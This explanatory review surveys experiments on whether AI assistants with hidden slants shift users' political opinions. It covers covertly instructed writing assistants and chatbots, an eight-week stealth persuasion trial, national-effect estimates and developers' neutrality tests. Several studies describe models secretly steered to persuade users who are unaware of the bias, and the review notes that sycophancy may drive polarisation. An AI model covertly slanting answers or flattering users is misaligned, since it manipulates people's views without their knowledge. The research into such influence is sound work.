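Each of these studies measured the effect of one or two conversations on a given issue, and most of that effect faded. An assistant's default framing can reach the same person every week, on many subjects, which might renew a small shift before it fades. None of these studies tested that, but a later eight-week field experiment did.

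## Does a slant nobody asked for change opinions?

Incidental influence is a change of opinion caused by slanted answers to users who did not ask for an argument. For example, someone might ask an assistant for help with a letter about school testing, or for an explanation of covenant marriage, and the slant of the answer might change her opinion. Researchers can't easily measure this with a real assistant, because nobody knows exactly how far its answers lean on a given subject, and there is no matching group of users who get unslanted answers. Most have instead slanted a model on purpose, hidden the slant from participants, and compared them with people who used a neutral model or none.

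### Writing with a slanted model

In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply in a mock Reddit discussion. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant that suggested the next sentence or two whenever they paused. It was built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society. For the other group, they instructed it to argue that social media is bad for society.

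In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people who had written with the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This is a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. (The standard deviation, or SD, measures how widely answers vary and lets researchers compare shifts on different scales.) The critical model shifted opinions by 0.19 SD in the other direction. No group wrote with a balanced assistant, so using any assistant might have had some effect, but that can't explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

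Participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model. Few noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose view the model supported said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose view it opposed. But the slant was heavy. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported its assigned side. The researchers had also picked a subject on which they expected few people to have entrenched views.

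Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues later tested more divisive subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). The subjects included the death penalty, standardised tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale than the control group's. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that this was also true of the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Most participants were unaware of the bias.

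Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that the suggestions had a stronger effect than similar arguments read as static text, so the information in them can't be the whole explanation. Jakesch and colleagues had proposed that people work out what they think partly from what they find themselves writing. This idea fits the comparison with static text, but it fits less well with the results for people who accepted no suggestions, unless they put the suggested arguments in their own words.

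### Asking a slanted chatbot

Most people who consult an assistant on a contested question ask it something and read the answer. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans two such tasks. Each person worked with a version of GPT-3.5 that was neutral or secretly leaned liberal or conservative.

In the first task, participants learned about two obscure subjects by questioning the model. One was something liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against wildlife trafficking, and the other was something conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. Participants used the model much like a search engine. About 81% began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the model's opinion.

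The participants' own opinions still changed. Democrats and Republicans who had used the liberal model supported the conservative subject less than those who had used the neutral model. The conservative model lowered support for the liberal subject in both parties. It did not increase Republicans' support for the conservative subject, probably because they already agreed with it. The results were the same among people who had known nothing about the subjects.

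In the second task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. They showed the model their plan, discussed it, and revised it. The table gives the average change in each service's share of the budget among people who used a model that leaned against their party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 pp | +5.0 pp |
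| Welfare | −2.7 pp | +3.4 pp |
| Public safety | +3.0 pp | −6.6 pp |
| Veterans | +5.5 pp | −1.8 pp |

Four of these eight changes differed clearly from the changes among people who used the neutral model: education in both groups, veterans among Democrats, and public safety among Republicans. Participants who recognised the bias moved about as much as those who did not. The researchers could not assign people to notice the bias, so this is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to think that noticing bias protects users from its influence.

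The budget task is further from default framing than the first task, because 48% of participants asked the model for its opinion on the budget, and people who ask for advice expect a recommendation. The researchers had also told the slanted models which side to take on each subject, so the slant was again heavier than in an ordinary answer.

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, set out to test framing by itself. They had 336 Americans exchange at least six messages about defence spending with one of three chatbots. Participants rated whether spending should fall or rise on an eight-point scale, both before and after the conversation. All three chatbots used the same accurate budget facts, but one was neutral, one favoured higher spending and one favoured lower spending. The two slanted chatbots both appealed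 to fiscal responsibility without naming it.

Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured higher spending, and fell by 0.44 with the other slanted chatbot and 0.25 with the neutral one. Only the chatbot favouring higher spending differed reliably from the neutral one, by 0.43 points. Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone is enough to change opinions, but they gave both slanted chatbots hidden instructions to "persuasively convince the user". The experiment is therefore better evidence that covert persuasion can work without false facts than that framing alone is enough.

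They also report a backfire effect, in which people paired with a chatbot whose values they did not share became more committed to their original view. Their counts offer little support for this. Of 35 conservatives who talked with the chatbot that favoured cuts, 12 wanted higher spending, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked with the neutral one.

### When nobody slants the model

Opinions also moved among people who used the neutral models. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, the neutral model shifted both parties in a liberal direction on the liberal subjects, and the liberal model shifted them no further. This neutral model had declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass statements, so a questionnaire audit would have found little wrong with it. An assistant that avoids taking sides could still move people through the information it includes. But the experiment had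 no group that learned about the subjects in some other way, and people may like a law more after learning that it protects wildlife, even if the information has no slant.

Potter, Lai and colleagues, whose simulated vote had shown models preferring Joe Biden, also tested how unmodified models affect people. In 2024 they had 935 registered US voters discuss Biden and Donald Trump over five exchanges with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, without telling the models to persuade anyone. About 20% of Trump's supporters reduced their support for him. The models may not have caused all of these changes, because some people give slightly different ratings when asked twice.

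*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stricter test with three groups. One group talked with a model instructed to argue for a side, one talked with a model that answered as it does by default, and one had no conversation. The instructed models clearly moved people towards their side. The default models had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance would interest them. This is the most direct evidence against a large effect from models' default slant, at least after a single conversation.

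A conversation can change opinions without moving them towards the model's politics. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals, such as building more nuclear plants or giving every adult $1,000 a month, and the rest discussed travel. The models had only minimal instructions to act as discussion partners. About 44% of those who discussed proposals said the conversation had changed their views.

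To judge whether such changes were healthy, the researchers used deliberative polls as their standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, debates in small groups, and questions competing experts, giving its opinions before and after. Earlier polls had covered the same 65 proposals. The proposals that gained support in those polls also tended to gain it after conversations with the models. This pattern did not appear among people who had talked about travel.

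This is somewhat reassuring, because a slanted model that pushed people in arbitrary directions would probably not have matched the polls. But as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, organisers have to choose what goes into the briefings. If the briefings and the models leaned the same way, the models would pass the benchmark despite their slant. Deliberation in the polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, while talking with a model did not detectably change it. The researchers suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, since a model may contradict people less than their political opponents do.

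All six models had similar effects, although audits have given some of them quite different scores for slant. Differences in slant may matter little to users, but only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, too few to reveal a modest difference between models.

An assistant's influence also has to be compared with that of the source it replaces, often a search engine. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, ran randomised trials in the UK and found that people learned as much about politics from a chatbot as from searching the web. But a knowledge test doesn't measure how framing affects opinions. If one person read the pay-first answer on the minimum wage and another read the jobs-first answer, both could get every question right and still come away with different opinions.

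Advice about money is a useful parallel outside politics. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and had some of them talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics largely unchanged. A consistent lean in an assistant's advice can therefore affect what people do even if they learn little from it.

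### Arguing back

An assistant will usually give the other side's case to a user who objects to its answer, so its first framing matters more if people don't object. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to move each person towards the opposite opinion.

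People who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, and were persuaded more as a result. They apparently saw little point in arguing with it. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI was harder to persuade, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones.

This seems to conflict with the British experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in which labelling a chatbot as AI made no difference to its persuasiveness. The two results may be compatible, because the British participants could have assumed they were talking to an AI even without a label, while Tomaino led half of the participants to believe their partner was human. The topics may also matter, since people who are easily persuaded about when to exercise may be more resistant on abortion.

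### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted assistant

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and surveyed participants soon afterwards. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let participants choose what to talk about. They gave 3,160 people access to a custom-built chatbot and randomly assigned them to one of three groups.

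For the first group, the chatbot covertly argued against the participant's existing view on one economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used the unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

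Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. One overt conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The overt effect was about 11 times as large in SDs and about 21 times as large in percentage points. The SD comparison is more informative, because rounding affects a figure as small as 1 point a lot and a yes-or-no question registers only the people who switch sides.

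By a rough calculation, the small estimate has a margin of error of about 0.09 SD, assuming three equal groups of about 1,050 people and a simple comparison between two of them. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could reduce this to about 0.05. The true effect of covert argument could therefore be zero, or roughly three times the estimate. Even at 0.12 SD, the top of the wider range, it would be only a third of the overt effect.

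The meaning of the headline figures depends heavily on how often the policy came up, which they don't include. If every participant discussed it, covert argument hardly works. If only one in ten did, those people must have moved by an average of 0.34 SD, almost as much as the people in the overt conversation. The second possibility is plausible, since few Americans asked chatbots even about the midterms, and a single economic policy is a much narrower subject. But a policy can also come up in a question about rent or a pay rise that the user wouldn't think of as political.

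### Why short and long experiments disagree

The effect of a slanted answer on the average user depends on what share of users see it, how far it moves them, and how much of the effect lasts. In a short experiment, everyone sees the slanted material, and researchers measure the effect before it can fade. Suppose a slanted answer moves people by 0.22 SD, as the favourable writing assistant did. If 40% of users receive such an answer, and 40% of the effect remains when researchers survey them, the average shift across all users is 0.22 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.035 SD.

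This is almost exactly what Velez and colleagues found. The match proves nothing, because the figure of 40% of users is made up. The 40% for persistence is more realistic because it is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured a month after an overt conversation, but covert influence may fade at a different rate. The calculation does show that a sizeable effect in the laboratory is compatible with a tiny one over eight weeks.

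Fading also narrows the gap between the covert and overt results. The overt conversation came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. If it faded at the rate seen in the British experiment, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD within a month. That would be four times the covert effect instead of eleven.

A real default could change opinions more than the covert chatbot did. The chatbot argued about one policy, while an assistant's slant may affect its answers on taxes, rent, policing and many other subjects, and a small shift on one could make a shift on the next more likely. People may also use an assistant for years rather than eight weeks. Finally, the chatbot always argued against what the person already believed, whereas a real default reaches many people who have no view yet. Existing beliefs are probably the hardest opinions to change, and the writing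 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that a slant against them is also the easiest to notice.

But the covert chatbot was instructed to argue, and an ordinary assistant is not, so a default slant should have a smaller effect per answer. The null result for unsteered models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* supports this. A default slant also strengthens the views of users who already share it, and no experiment here measured how much that matters.

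The evidence suggests that an unrequested slant shifts opinion on a single familiar issue by an average of about one percentage point or less over a couple of months. The effect is probably larger on subjects people are learning about for the first time, such as those Fisher and colleagues used, and among the minority who regularly discuss politics with an assistant. Nobody has measured the effect over several years.

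Some researchers think even the overt results are weak evidence about the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that an ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, although any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology.

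This argument is stronger against overt persuasion than against default framing. A campaign's chatbot has to attract an audience, and most people avoid being lectured about politics, whereas people already use assistants for other reasons. An assistant's influence would also be harder to detect, because there would be no campaign to investigate and no start date. If ChatGPT's answers had moved American opinion on rent control by one point since 2023, an ordinary poll with a three-point margin of error could not detect the shift. A larger poll could not show that the answers caused it without some way to separate their effect from that of rising rents.

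## What could a shared slant do to public opinion as a whole?

Even a small slant could move a country's average opinion if every user encountered it. If an assistant's answers instead erred to the left for some users and to the right for others, the errors would mostly cancel out. A small shift in the average could matter because some elections are decided by very narrow margins.

### A rough estimate

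The shift in opinion across all adults is the product of four quantities: the share of adults who use an assistant, the share of those users who raise the issue, the average effect on those who raise it, and the fraction of that effect that lasts. The figures below are illustrative assumptions for one issue in the United States.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use an assistant | 50% | 50% |
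| Users who raise the issue | 10% | 60% |
| Average effect on them | 0.6 pp | 5 pp |
| Fraction that lasts | 15% | 60% |
| Shift across all adults | 0.0045 pp | 0.9 pp |

The low column's figure is one in ten chatbot users, because Pew's October survey implies that about one in six was looking for election information, and a single policy is a narrower subject. The high column's 60% is generous because it amounts to 30% of all adults, while Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 56% never use chatbots for information about politics.

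The low effect, 0.6 pp, is the earlier rough figure for an answer with six claims on one side and four on the other. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* reports a null result for unsteered models, so zero would also be defensible. The high effect is half of what Jakesch and colleagues found with a heavily slanted writing assistant.

The low estimate of the fraction that lasts is 15%, the share of the AI's effect that remained five to ten months after the contest with debaters. The high estimate is 57%, from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), in which a chatbot argued for cheaper college fees for immigrants without legal status. That much of its effect remained after five weeks, measured on an average of three questions. When measured by the share of people in favour of the policy, the effect fell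 from about 13 points to 5, so only about 38% remained.

In the low case one adult in 22,000 changes sides, and in the high case nearly one in a hundred, a 200-fold difference. Almost none of this uncertainty comes from how many people use AI. Both results count the half of adults who use chatbots. Counting instead the six in ten who told Gottfried and colleagues that they read AI summaries in search results would raise both by only a fifth.

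The table also assumes that each person gets only one slanted answer. Suppose instead that a user gets a slanted answer on the subject every week, and that 80% of each answer's effect remains from one week to the next, which leaves about 40% after a month. The combined effect, measured just before each new answer, would grow toward a limit of 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or four times the effect of a single answer. After eight weeks it would be more than 80% of the way there, so if a single answer shifts opinion by 5 points, this user would have moved by over 16.

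Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla looked for such a build-up over eight weeks and found an average shift of about one point. Either few people raise the same policy every week, or repeated arguments add much less than the first.

Their field experiment is a better starting point than the table because it measured several of the quantities together. The policy had to come up naturally, so the one-point average already includes participants who never mentioned it. Multiplying that average by the share of users who raise an issue would count the rarity of the topic twice. Using the 10% in the table's low column would make the estimate ten times too small.

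The experiment's result still needs two adjustments before it can apply to all adults. About half of adults don't use assistants. Also, the covert chatbot argued against whatever each participant believed, whereas a real slant pushes everyone the same way and can't convert people who already agree. If half of users already agree, one point in the experiment becomes half a point among users and a quarter of a point among all adults. Given the experiment's margin of error, the true figure for all adults could be anywhere from zero to about three-quarters of a point.

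Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 0.24 percentage points, and George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 0.009. If a quarter of a percent of voters had switched from the winner to the runner-up, the margin would have moved by half a point, because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. That could have reversed both results. But people who change their mind about one policy usually vote as they did before. If a slant changed the minds of a quarter of a percent of voters about one policy, and one in ten of those voters also switched candidates, the margin would move by 0.05 points. That could have reversed the result in Florida but not in Georgia. A slant in answers about many policies, or about the candidates, could have a larger effect.

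### A television channel as a yardstick

Fox News is a rare case where economists could measure how a slanted source affected votes. The channel launched in October 1996, and cable companies added it at different times in different places. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared towns that had it by the 2000 election with similar towns that did not. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote grew by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in the towns with Fox. Since only about a third of American households could get the channel, DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated its national effect at 0.15 to 0.2 points.

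The effect later grew. In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu estimated that without Fox the Republican vote share would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. They used Fox's position in the cable line-up, which affects how much people watch it for reasons unrelated to their politics. The 2008 figure is less secure than the comparison between towns because it depends on a model of how viewers choose channels.

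A quarter-point shift in opinion on one policy is thus in the same range as Fox's early national effect on votes, though votes are harder to move. Fox viewers watched hours of politics every week, while most people's conversations with an assistant are about something else. On the other hand, viewers could recognize Fox's political slant. Fox's effect also grew between 2000 and 2008, which is a reason not to treat an eight-week result from 2026 as an upper limit.

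Researchers can't repeat the Fox study with ChatGPT. OpenAI released it to nearly the whole country on the same day, so there are no similar towns without it to compare. An effect as large as the one DellaVigna and Kaplan found could exist and go unmeasured.

### Why it matters that there are few assistants

Cable viewers could also watch channels that leaned the other way, which limited any one channel's effect on national opinion. Competition between AI assistants would dilute a slant in the same way only if their slants differed. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a published finding, shows how much the effect on public opinion depends on that difference.

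Suppose nobody knows in advance which way each developer's choices will tilt its assistant. Each slant is a random quantity with variance σ², so its typical size is σ. The average slant that the public meets is the sum of the assistants' slants, each weighted by its share of political conversations. Let H be the sum of the squared shares, a standard index of market concentration, and let ρ be the correlation between any two assistants' slants. Then:

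variance of the average slant = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

The assistants' separate contributions add up to Hσ². Pairs of assistants add another ρσ²(1 − H), because the products of different assistants' shares sum to 1 − H. Rearranging the total gives the formula.

With four assistants that handle 50, 25, 15 and 10% of conversations, H is 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0225 + 0.01, or 0.345. If their slants are unrelated (ρ = 0), the variance falls to 0.345σ². If their slants are closely related (ρ = 0.8), it is (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.345)σ², or 0.869σ². The table gives the square roots, which are easier to compare because they are in the same units as the slant.

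| Market | H | Typical average slant, ρ = 0 | Typical average slant, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| Four, with 50, 25, 15 and 10% | 0.345 | 0.59σ | 0.93σ |
| Ten of equal size | 0.10 | 0.32σ | 0.91σ |
| A hundred of equal size | 0.01 | 0.10σ | 0.90σ |

If the assistants' slants are unrelated, going from four assistants to a hundred removes most of the overall slant that remains with four. If the correlation between slants, ρ, is 0.8, the same increase lowers the typical overall slant only from 0.93σ to 0.90σ. If a slant of size σ would move national opinion by a quarter of a point, the four assistants would typically move it by 0.15 points when their slants are unrelated and by 0.23 points when ρ is 0.8.

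Nobody has estimated ρ for real assistants, and 0.8 is a made-up value. ρ is probably well above zero, because developers train on much of the same web text and their search systems find many of the same pages. But an owner can pull one assistant away from the others, as happened with Grok. The model also leaves out any lean that all assistants are already known to share, such as the left-of-centre one that most audits find. A shared lean shifts the average, not the variance, so adding competitors with the same lean wouldn't reduce it.

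If assistants had unrelated slants, those slants would tend to cancel out in the national average, but a person who uses one assistant would still get that assistant's slant. A hundred assistants with different slants could leave the average unchanged while moving people further apart.

### Other sources, reluctance and distrust

Most people hear about politics from sources other than AI assistants. In the May poll by caucusai and Change Research, 62% of voters expected to learn about candidates from friends, family or colleagues, and 57% from candidates' websites, while 58% said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot. The pollsters argue that the 15% who were likely to use one could still decide a close race. To move the whole electorate by half a point, those voters would have to move by 3.3 points on average. A deliberate attempt to persuade them could achieve that, but it is a lot to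 expect from ordinary answers.

People are also wary of what AI tools tell them about candidates. Only 14% of the voters in that poll thought the tools gave more accurate information about candidates than the candidates did, while 36% thought the candidates were more accurate and another 36% trusted neither. Verasight found that 63% of adults were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

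*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) showed in a study of 2,144 Americans that distrust reduces persuasion. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that rent control increases the supply and quality of affordable housing. They discussed it for three rounds with ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to persuade them of the economists' view without making anything up.

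Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Others read the same warning along with facts chosen to link Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 |
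| The same, with the facts and photograph of Altman | 0.86 |

The stronger warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16 to 40%. It also lowered the share of people who gave up the belief altogether from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants who read it wrote more and argued back more. A general notice that AI systems may be biased, with no mention of a party, made no detectable difference. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a brief intervention.

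So even a pointed warning given moments before the conversation left almost three-quarters of the effect in place. Outside an experiment, people may have heard such a warning months earlier, or so often that they no longer notice it. Their distrust also depends on their party. Even without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. If the real slant is to the left, the people it would otherwise sway are the most likely to discount it. Some may switch to an assistant that suits them better. That would lower ρ, and the shared slant with it, but more people would get answers that confirm what they already think.

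### Evidence from outside experiments

Tadepalli finds no visible effects of AI in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending and lost badly, and polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. One campaign that sent chatbot text messages got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on such operations reached a sizable real audience.

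This is decent evidence against the more dramatic predictions about AI campaigning, but it has little bearing on default framing. The comparison with polls, for example, wouldn't detect a default slant. If ChatGPT had been nudging opinion for three years, the people it nudged would have told pollsters their new opinions and voted accordingly, so the polls would have looked just as accurate.

Simon attributes the gap between experiments and elections to attention, arguing that getting people to listen is harder than persuading them. Chen and colleagues had this difficulty when they advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 wrote at least two messages. The researchers also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would remain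 when the advertisement ran on YouTube. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

A default answer should lose less of its effect than an advertisement does, because the user asked for the answer. If only 14% of the effect remained, as with an advertisement, the high case in the first table would fall from 0.9 points to about 0.13.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also gives more weight to the lack of visible impact than to the experiments, and places AI's overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and an ordinary professional's. This judgement rests partly on a general impression of the world, and a shift in opinion of a quarter of a point would be too small to notice that way.

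The largest observational study, *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different kind of effect. It analysed millions of comments posted on Reddit's biggest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, scoring each by how closely its words and phrases resembled those that liberal or conservative members of Congress used in their 2021 speeches.

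After the release, comments by liberals became more liberal and comments by conservatives became more conservative. The average change was large enough to move a typical commenter on either side into the most extreme 30% of that side. Commenters near the centre moved slightly to the left. Comments also became less toxic and hostile, including those that showed no sign of AI help.

Sycophancy fits the main result, polarisation, better than a shared slant does, because a shared slant would have moved both sides in the same direction. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered, which amplified agreement within a party and softened disagreement across parties. The polarisation was concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help.

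But the study measured language, and someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a conservative argument may sound more like a conservative senator without changing their mind. The researchers also had to infer AI use from clues such as length and predictability. The midterms took place three weeks before ChatGPT came out. Wang and colleagues ran several tests to rule them out as the cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't exclude everything else that changed. The small leftward shift near the centre is consistent with a weak shared slant, but the same doubts apply to it.

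### Consensus, moderation and narrowing

A shared slant towards the evidence could also leave the public better informed, if assistants explain expert findings accurately and patiently. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, about a third of the people who read no warning abandoned a mistaken economic belief after three rounds of conversation. ChatGPT persuaded both Democrats and Republicans.

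The pull towards accuracy isn't automatic, though. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view and to be truthful, and Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth when models were free to mislead. More encouragingly, participants whom the model had talked out of a conspiracy theory then wrote much more accurate mock social media posts, while the posts of those it had talked into one changed little. Later corrections also undid the false beliefs. If the difference in posts holds outside the experiment, accurate persuasion would spread from person to person more readily than misleading persuasion.

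Expert agreement also settles less of a contested question than it appears to. A reader can accept that rent control reduces the supply of housing and still support it because it keeps current tenants in their homes. Learning the economists' view changes what she believes about the effect on supply, but not necessarily how much that effect matters to her. An assistant that opens with the point experts agree on and mentions the tenants last would be accurate, but it might leave her thinking that experts had settled whether rent control is good policy.

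Assistants might also make people less certain. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations about housing, immigration and economic policy in which the AI had instructions to either strengthen or weaken the participant's view. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign that they could raise it. Lower confidence might make politics more moderate. It might also make people easier to sway, since someone unsure how to weigh two considerations is more open to whichever comes first. The finding is hard to reconcile with the Reddit study, unless people can write more extreme comments while feeling less sure of them.

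A shared slant could also gradually reduce the number of arguments people encounter, even if the balance between left and right never moved. Suppose an unusual argument about rent control appears in one article in twenty. Someone who reads twenty unrelated articles has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once. An assistant trained on all of those articles may never mention it if it always answers with the five most common arguments. Its users would then repeat those five in conversations, essays and posts, and developers would train later models on some of that writing.

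There is little evidence that a shared slant narrows the range of arguments people use. Curious people may well end up with a wider range than before, because they can ask for less common arguments and an assistant can supply far more of them than any newspaper could print. The Reddit study gives some support to the worry about narrowing, since AI-assisted comments tended to echo the posts they answered, even across party lines. Opinion polls would be a poor way to detect this, because support for rent control could stay at the same percentage while people's reasons for it became more alike.

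## Can a default answer be neutral?

OpenAI and Anthropic both aim for neutral answers to contested questions, and both publish scores for how close their models come. But "neutral" can mean at least six things, and an answer can be neutral in one sense but not in another. An answer might give each side equal space. An assistant might help users on opposite sides equally well when they make matching requests. It might keep its own opinions out of the answer. People on both sides might approve of the answer equally. The answer might follow the evidence, whichever side that helps. Or the assistant might decline to answer.

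### One question, three answers

Suppose an American user asks whether immigration raises crime, and whether the government should therefore admit fewer people. The first question is mostly factual, and most research in the United States has found that immigrants go to prison at lower rates than people born there. The second also depends on values. Someone can accept the research and still want less immigration because of housing costs, or reject it and still want to admit refugees.

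An evidence-first answer would report the research and its gaps, then give the case for and against lower immigration. A half-and-half answer would argue in one paragraph that immigration raises crime and should fall, then argue the opposite on both points in a paragraph of equal length. A refusal would send the user to the official statistics.

| Standard | Evidence-first answer | Half-and-half answer | Refusal |
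|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space | Fails on crime, passes on policy | Passes | Passes, with no space for either side |
| No opinion of its own | Passes, though some readers will take the research summary for an opinion | Passes | Passes |
| Fidelity to evidence | Passes | Fails, because it suggests that researchers are evenly divided | Contains nothing false, but withholds the evidence |
| Equal approval | Probably fails, because supporters of immigration will like it more | Probably comes closest | Perhaps equal, but low |

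Testing whether an assistant treats matched requests equally requires comparing its answers to them. For example, a tester could ask for one speech arguing that immigration makes the streets more dangerous and another arguing that it makes them safer. An assistant that sticks to the evidence would put more caveats in the first speech, and could therefore fail the test.

Sticking to the evidence doesn't settle the framing either. Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 400 burglaries a year, and 10,000 immigrants arrive who commit burglary at half the local rate. They add 20 burglaries, so the total rises to 420, while the rate per 100,000 people falls from 400 to about 382. An assistant can truthfully answer that burglary went up, citing the total, or that it went down, citing the rate.

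### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

For the test it published in October 2025, OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. One of the five is neutral, two are mildly slanted (one liberal, one conservative), and two are emotionally charged (again one of each). The neutral prompt on immigration is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. In the charged conservative prompt, the user complains of an invasion and asks why the military isn't protecting the border.

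GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the political stance in the user's message
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when the user hasn't asked for that
- refusing a political question without a valid reason

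The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Bias appeared mainly in replies to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in how models respond to loaded wording, while Törnberg and Schimmel found the reverse when askers stated their party.

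The reference answers follow OpenAI's Model Spec, so the test measures how well a model meets OpenAI's idea of objectivity. A grader whose standard comes from examples like the Spec's answer on taxing the wealthy might not detect when an answer presents one side's main point as fact and the other's as opinion.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. But most responses have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand dealt with a contested question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses to contested questions. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users got ten responses a week, 0.01% would be 1.2 million responses a week. The test also left out web search, which assistants usually rely on for election questions. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is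 its least biased model yet*, OpenAI's researchers think the public probably perceives more bias than they measured.

Anthropic's November 2025 test measures whether a model treats matched requests equally. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories and requests to weigh the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other would get a low score for even-handedness. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often the model refused.

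| Model | Even-handedness | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
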